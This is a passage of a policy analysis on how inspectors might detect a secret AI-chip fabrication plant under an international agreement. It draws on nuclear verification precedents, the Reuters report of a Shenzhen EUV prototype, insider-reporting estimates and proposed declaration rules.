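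However, lawful fabs buy the same wafers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists silicon wafers among the inputs that governments could restrict, but Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Suppose that ten lawful fabs, each as large as the first one in Arizona, order 1 percent more wafers than they use:

10 × 300,000 × 1% = 30,000 wafers

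The surplus would supply the secret fab for a year. Inspectors could detect the surplus only by accounting for each fab's wafers, including the spoiled ones, to within 1 percent.

Chip design may also help reveal a secret fab. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that the companies selling chip-design software (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA) could help verifiers limit the software to permitted work. Designers also need a process design kit, a set of data specific to the fab that will make the chip. A secret fab would have to give its kit to a design team, so more people would know that the fab existed. A state might still avoid detection by using a trusted team and copied software.

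### Ways around the suppliers

A state that expects an agreement can stockpile tools, parts and wafers before the market is monitored, and later leave some of its machines out of its declaration. Baker describes a system in which states declare their chip-making machines as well as their chips. Inspectors would watch the destruction of retired machines, because an owner could otherwise report a machine as scrapped and move it to a secret fab. Inspectors would also need a reliable first count of the machines that already exist when the agreement begins, and the obvious way to check it is against the manufacturers' sales records.

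Those records are less useful once machines change hands. Reuters reviewed listings on a Chinese auction site and found sales of older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. Its sources said that international banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment and that chains of intermediary companies sometimes hide the final buyer. A buyer with a lawful fab also has an innocent explanation for almost any tool, as Iraq did for its aluminium tubes.

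The auctioned machines were presumably the older type, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. They matter because a violator might not need the newest chips. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, gets its less advanced chips from DUV machines, and a rule that tracked only EUV machines would not cover a fab that used only DUV machines.

A state that makes its own chipmaking tools is the hardest to detect through its purchases. Kemp made a similar argument about home-built centrifuges, but a basic 1960s centrifuge is far simpler than an EUV machine. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001 and says the first commercially available chips made with EUV followed only in 2019. Very few states could attempt to build such machines. China is the obvious candidate, and an agreement on AI chips would achieve little without China.

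*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that China has an emerging domestic supply chain and already produces some notable AI chips. But Reuters' sources said that export restrictions had held back advanced chip production at Huawei for years, and in 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still listed ASML as the only maker of EUV machines. If China develops a complete set of its own tools, foreign suppliers will receive few orders that could reveal a secret factory.

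A state could also expand its chip industry openly under an agreement and then withdraw, keeping fabs that could make chips for many years. The draft treaty's commentary calls this especially concerning. Better detection would not help, because the fabs would not be secret.

### The lithography machine in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. They had completed it early that year, and it filled nearly an entire factory floor. It could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

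Former ASML engineers had copied the company's technology, using parts from its older machines and restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. The optics were the weakest part, because the team had struggled to obtain mirrors similar to those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. Dependence on a few suppliers slowed the project but did not stop it.

The organisers took secrecy seriously. One recruit received an identity card in a false name, then recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. Huawei, which coordinated much of the wider effort, kept its teams isolated from one another. Its chip staff often slept on site during the working week, and those with the most sensitive tasks had limited access to their phones.

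People who knew about the project exposed it anyway. Two of them gave Reuters the central account, and others confirmed parts of it. Reuters also checked government policy documents, patent filings and auction listings, which support the account of a recruitment drive and a trade in used tools. But the claims about the prototype's existence and condition come from anonymous sources. Neither Huawei nor the Chinese authorities responded to Reuters. Some of the sources may have had permission to talk, since the story also publicized Chinese progress.

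The project became public up to six years after it began. China started recruiting chip experts from abroad in 2019, and Reuters describes the prototype as the culmination of a six-year push for self-sufficiency in chips, but work in the Shenzhen laboratory may have started later. The machine was completed less than a year before the project became public. Reuters does not say whether a foreign intelligence service already knew about the laboratory, so the case does not show how long the project went undetected.

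Some clues had appeared earlier. Two ASML employees in the Netherlands said Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, led a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 a research institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Anyone who collected these facts could have concluded that China was working hard on EUV, but the facts would not have revealed the laboratory in Shenzhen or how far the work had got. North Korea's tube purchases had similarly pointed to enrichment without revealing a plant.

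ASML's chief executive said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a machine that can make chips commercially, but he gave no sign of knowing that a prototype was already generating EUV light. ASML says it cannot control where former employees work, and European privacy laws limit how far it can track them. In Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), a prominent China watcher called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

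The case is encouraging for those who rely on human sources, because false names and isolated teams failed to keep a major state project secret. But it is a single case that became known because people talked, so it is weak evidence of how often such projects stay hidden. China had also not promised not to build lithography machines. Insiders at a fab that broke a treaty might face harsher punishment for talking, though some might also feel a stronger duty to talk.

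### More insiders than a centrifuge plant

South Africa's bomb programme reportedly never had more than 300 staff at once, whereas each of TSMC's Arizona fabs is expected to need more than 1,000. Building the first two took more than 10,000 workers. Some people at a secret fab's toolmakers, gas suppliers and chip designers would also know something about it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) relies partly on numbers like these. It describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI. Three use technical devices in or near AI chips. The other three use whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence services, and they depend on how hard it is to get a large group to keep a secret. The paper's headcounts are for AI developers, such as the 287 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-4. Judged by headcount, a fab with more than 1,000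 staff should be at least as hard to keep secret.

A simple calculation shows how numbers help. If each of *n* insiders independently has a probability *p* of reporting the site in a given year, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Chance that any one insider reports in a year | 300 insiders | 1,500 insiders | 10,000 insiders |
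|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 14% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 10% |

A larger staff makes exposure much more likely, but fear can cancel this effect. Ten thousand people who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting a site are less likely to expose it than 300 people who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. These chances are also not really independent, since the same guards watch everyone and one arrest can silence the rest. At Kangson, a defector's report reached other governments perhaps 13 years after the main building was built.

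Baker and colleagues therefore rate the effectiveness of all three human layers as "unclear". They point out that a violator could use a small, carefully vetted group and keep it under surveillance. This would be harder at a fab than in a research team, because a fab needs many kinds of specialist to run. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. If several of them moved to unexplained jobs, that might give an early warning, though it would not reveal the site's location.

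An insider also has to realise there is something to report. A worker installing air filters in a cleanroom would probably guess the building was a fab but might assume it was legal. Secret production inside a declared fab would depend on fewer people, but perhaps still many. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because it requires several approvals and staff test the result for anomalies. A government that controlled the company could presumably bypass some of those steps.

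### What intercepted messages could add

At Fordow, intercepted communications revealed how many centrifuges were planned, and at Al Kibar, files from an official's computer established what the building was for. Similar material could be even more useful for investigating a chip factory, because a stolen maintenance log or production recipe might reveal which generation of chips it makes, which images cannot show.

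A fab would also generate more messages than a centrifuge plant, since it deals with more companies and keeps buying after it opens. In a country with a large lawful chip industry, though, those messages would look like ordinary business. At Fordow, intelligence services already suspected a mountain site and could connect intercepted communications to it. Without a location or name to start from, an analyst might see nothing unusual in a secret fab's orders. A careful organiser can also reduce what there is to intercept, as the restrictions on phones at Huawei show.

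Verification proposals contain little about this channel. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found that five included protection for whistleblowers but only two included cyber or signals intelligence. They also did not estimate how small or well hidden a site must be before such intelligence fails.

International inspectors would probably have to get this material from governments. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated facilities that turned out to be undeclared. Tips from intelligence services mainly prompted the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran. In Iraq, the agency had special powers from the Security Council. The agency's routine work did not provide the main lead in any of the four. Baker and colleagues expect countries with weak intelligence services to rely on the rivalry between stronger powers, for example by trusting the United States and China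 to watch each other. That gives them some protection, but each power would still decide when to share what it knew.

### What the verification proposals rest on

Several works make claims about secret chip production or about ways to expose it, on different kinds of evidence:

| Source | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | National intelligence tools, monitoring of suppliers' sales and challenge inspections could detect undeclared fabs | Analogy with nuclear arms control |
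| Scher and Thiergart | Covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" | A judgement in a table of feasibility estimates |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | The supply chain would be hard to copy in secret | The small number of suppliers, with a caveat about China |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could expose violations of AI rules | Existing literature and 18 expert interviews |
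| Koopmanschap and Barten | Secret fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today | The size and complexity of fabs |
| Scher | Whistleblowers are the most promising way to find covert AI research | An informal ranking and precedents from other fields |

These works offer arguments and expert judgements. None reports a test in which someone tried to hide a fab, or a purchase for one, and someone else tried to find it. The arguments can still be good, and anyone can check the dependence on ASML. But the works' agreement adds less confidence than it seems to, because they cite one another and their arguments rest on the same few bottlenecks. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, is an informal guide to Scher and Thiergart's work. It repeats the claim that the supply chain is easier to secure than data centres are, but adds no new evidence.

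Scher and Thiergart write that many verification methods require secret chip production to be infeasible, and they leave a fuller discussion of how to ensure this to other work. They also warn that very capable AI systems might find new ways to make advanced chips, which could bypass today's bottlenecks.

Baker goes into more detail, but his confidence does not clearly extend to secret fabs. He lists the methods he thinks could each catch at least 90 percent of attempted violations. The list includes ways to find undeclared chip-making machines, but he described those for declared fabs, where inspectors can look around. The list does not separately mention the three methods for undeclared fabs.

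A short list of manufacturers does not guarantee that anyone knows where their products are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It could not individually identify the owners of the other 4.5 million, or 22 percent. Inspectors with access to sales records would do better, and EUV machines should be easier to track than chips because they are enormous and few, whereas companies sell chips by the million.

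### Adding up the years

The delays in the nuclear record give a rough idea of how much a secret fab could produce before inspectors or the public heard of it. Suppose that the fab takes three and a half years to reach first production, as TSMC's first Arizona fab did. Suppose also that it is a tenth of that fab's size and makes 900,000 processors a year at full output, the illustrative figure for a fab of this size, and that output rises steadily from zero to that level over the first year. After at least a year of production, its total is:

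processors made = 900,000 × (years since first production − 0.5)

The table applies the delay at each nuclear site, from the start of construction until inspectors or the public officially learned of it:

| Delay borrowed from | Construction to disclosure | Time in production | Processors already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon hall | About 1½ years | None | None |
| Natanz | 1 to 2½ years | None | None |
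| Fordow, from 2006 or 2007 | 2¼ to 3¼ years | None | None |
| Al Kibar | Nearly 7 years | 3.2 to 3.5 years | 2.4 to 2.7 million |
| Fordow, from the original 2002 project | About 7½ years | About 4 years | About 3.2 million |
| Kangson | 16 to 17 years | About 13 years | 11 to 12 million |

With a delay like Al Kibar's, the fab would have made the equivalent of at least 12 percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch counted.

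A much smaller number of chips would also matter. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might be able to hide a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each secret processor matched an H100, the fab would make the first 10,000 in about eight weeks and 100,000 in under six months, even while output was still rising. Closing the fab after that would not recover the chips, and inspectors would have to search for a data centre that is easier to hide than the fab was. They would therefore need to find a secret fab before it starts production or soon after.

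Both the time to first production and the time to detection are uncertain. A secret builder would probably be slower than TSMC. If first production took seven years, a detection delay like Al Kibar's would leave no time for production, although one like Kangson's would leave nine or ten years. Detection could also be faster than at the nuclear sites, because a fab is larger and involves more outsiders. The EUV prototype took up to six years to become public, but a whole fab would be harder to conceal than a single machine in a laboratory.

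### Earlier declarations and safer ways to report

Modified Code 3.1 requires states to declare a nuclear plant when they decide to build it, rather than shortly before nuclear material arrives, as the earlier rule did. Negotiators of a chip agreement would have to choose between similar deadlines. If states had to give notice only 180 days before a fab processed its first wafer, a builder as fast as TSMC could lawfully keep the site secret for about three years. If they had to give notice when they decided to build, a state that kept a fab secret would violate the agreement before construction started.

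A state planning a secret fab would not declare it under either rule, so a duty to declare earlier would do little by itself to reveal where the fab was. It could do more to shorten the disclosure lag. Any unregistered fab would be a breach, whatever its chips were for, so governments would have less reason to wait until the site's purpose was undeniable, as they did at Fordow. Deliveries of lithography tools to an unregistered site would be strong evidence of a breach, possibly before the site had made any chips. Governments would still sometimes keep quiet to protect a source or avoid a war.

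States should also write the deadline into the treaty itself, to avoid the kind of legal dispute that followed when Iran tried to drop Modified Code 3.1.

An early register would also help insiders, because a construction worker or supplier could check whether a site was on it. Baker and colleagues propose something similar for AI developers, whose employees could confidentially view some of the claims their employer had made to verifiers. They would also give employees regular in-person meetings with verifiers, so that a government could not easily cut off contact, and consider paying for information. Scher would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He models the payments on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

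That programme shows that money and legal protection can persuade people to report financial misconduct. It is weak evidence that they would persuade engineers in a guarded compound, who may have no safe way to contact anyone and whose families the state may be able to punish. Regular meetings also require the government's cooperation, and a government would not arrange them at a site it denied having.

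Protected channels would probably work better for people outside a secret project, at the declared fabs, toolmakers and construction firms that its organisers try to recruit or buy from. In the Shenzhen case, the ASML employees Huawei had approached were still in the Netherlands and could have spoken to an inspector there without much danger. Their reports could have raised suspicion some five years before the story became public, but would probably not have located the laboratory.

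Once a tip names a place, inspectors need access to it. Baker relies on challenge inspections, and Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has used that power, so nobody knows whether a government hiding a facility would comply. A nine-month delay, like the one at Kumchang-ri, would let a small fab at full output make another 675,000 processors.
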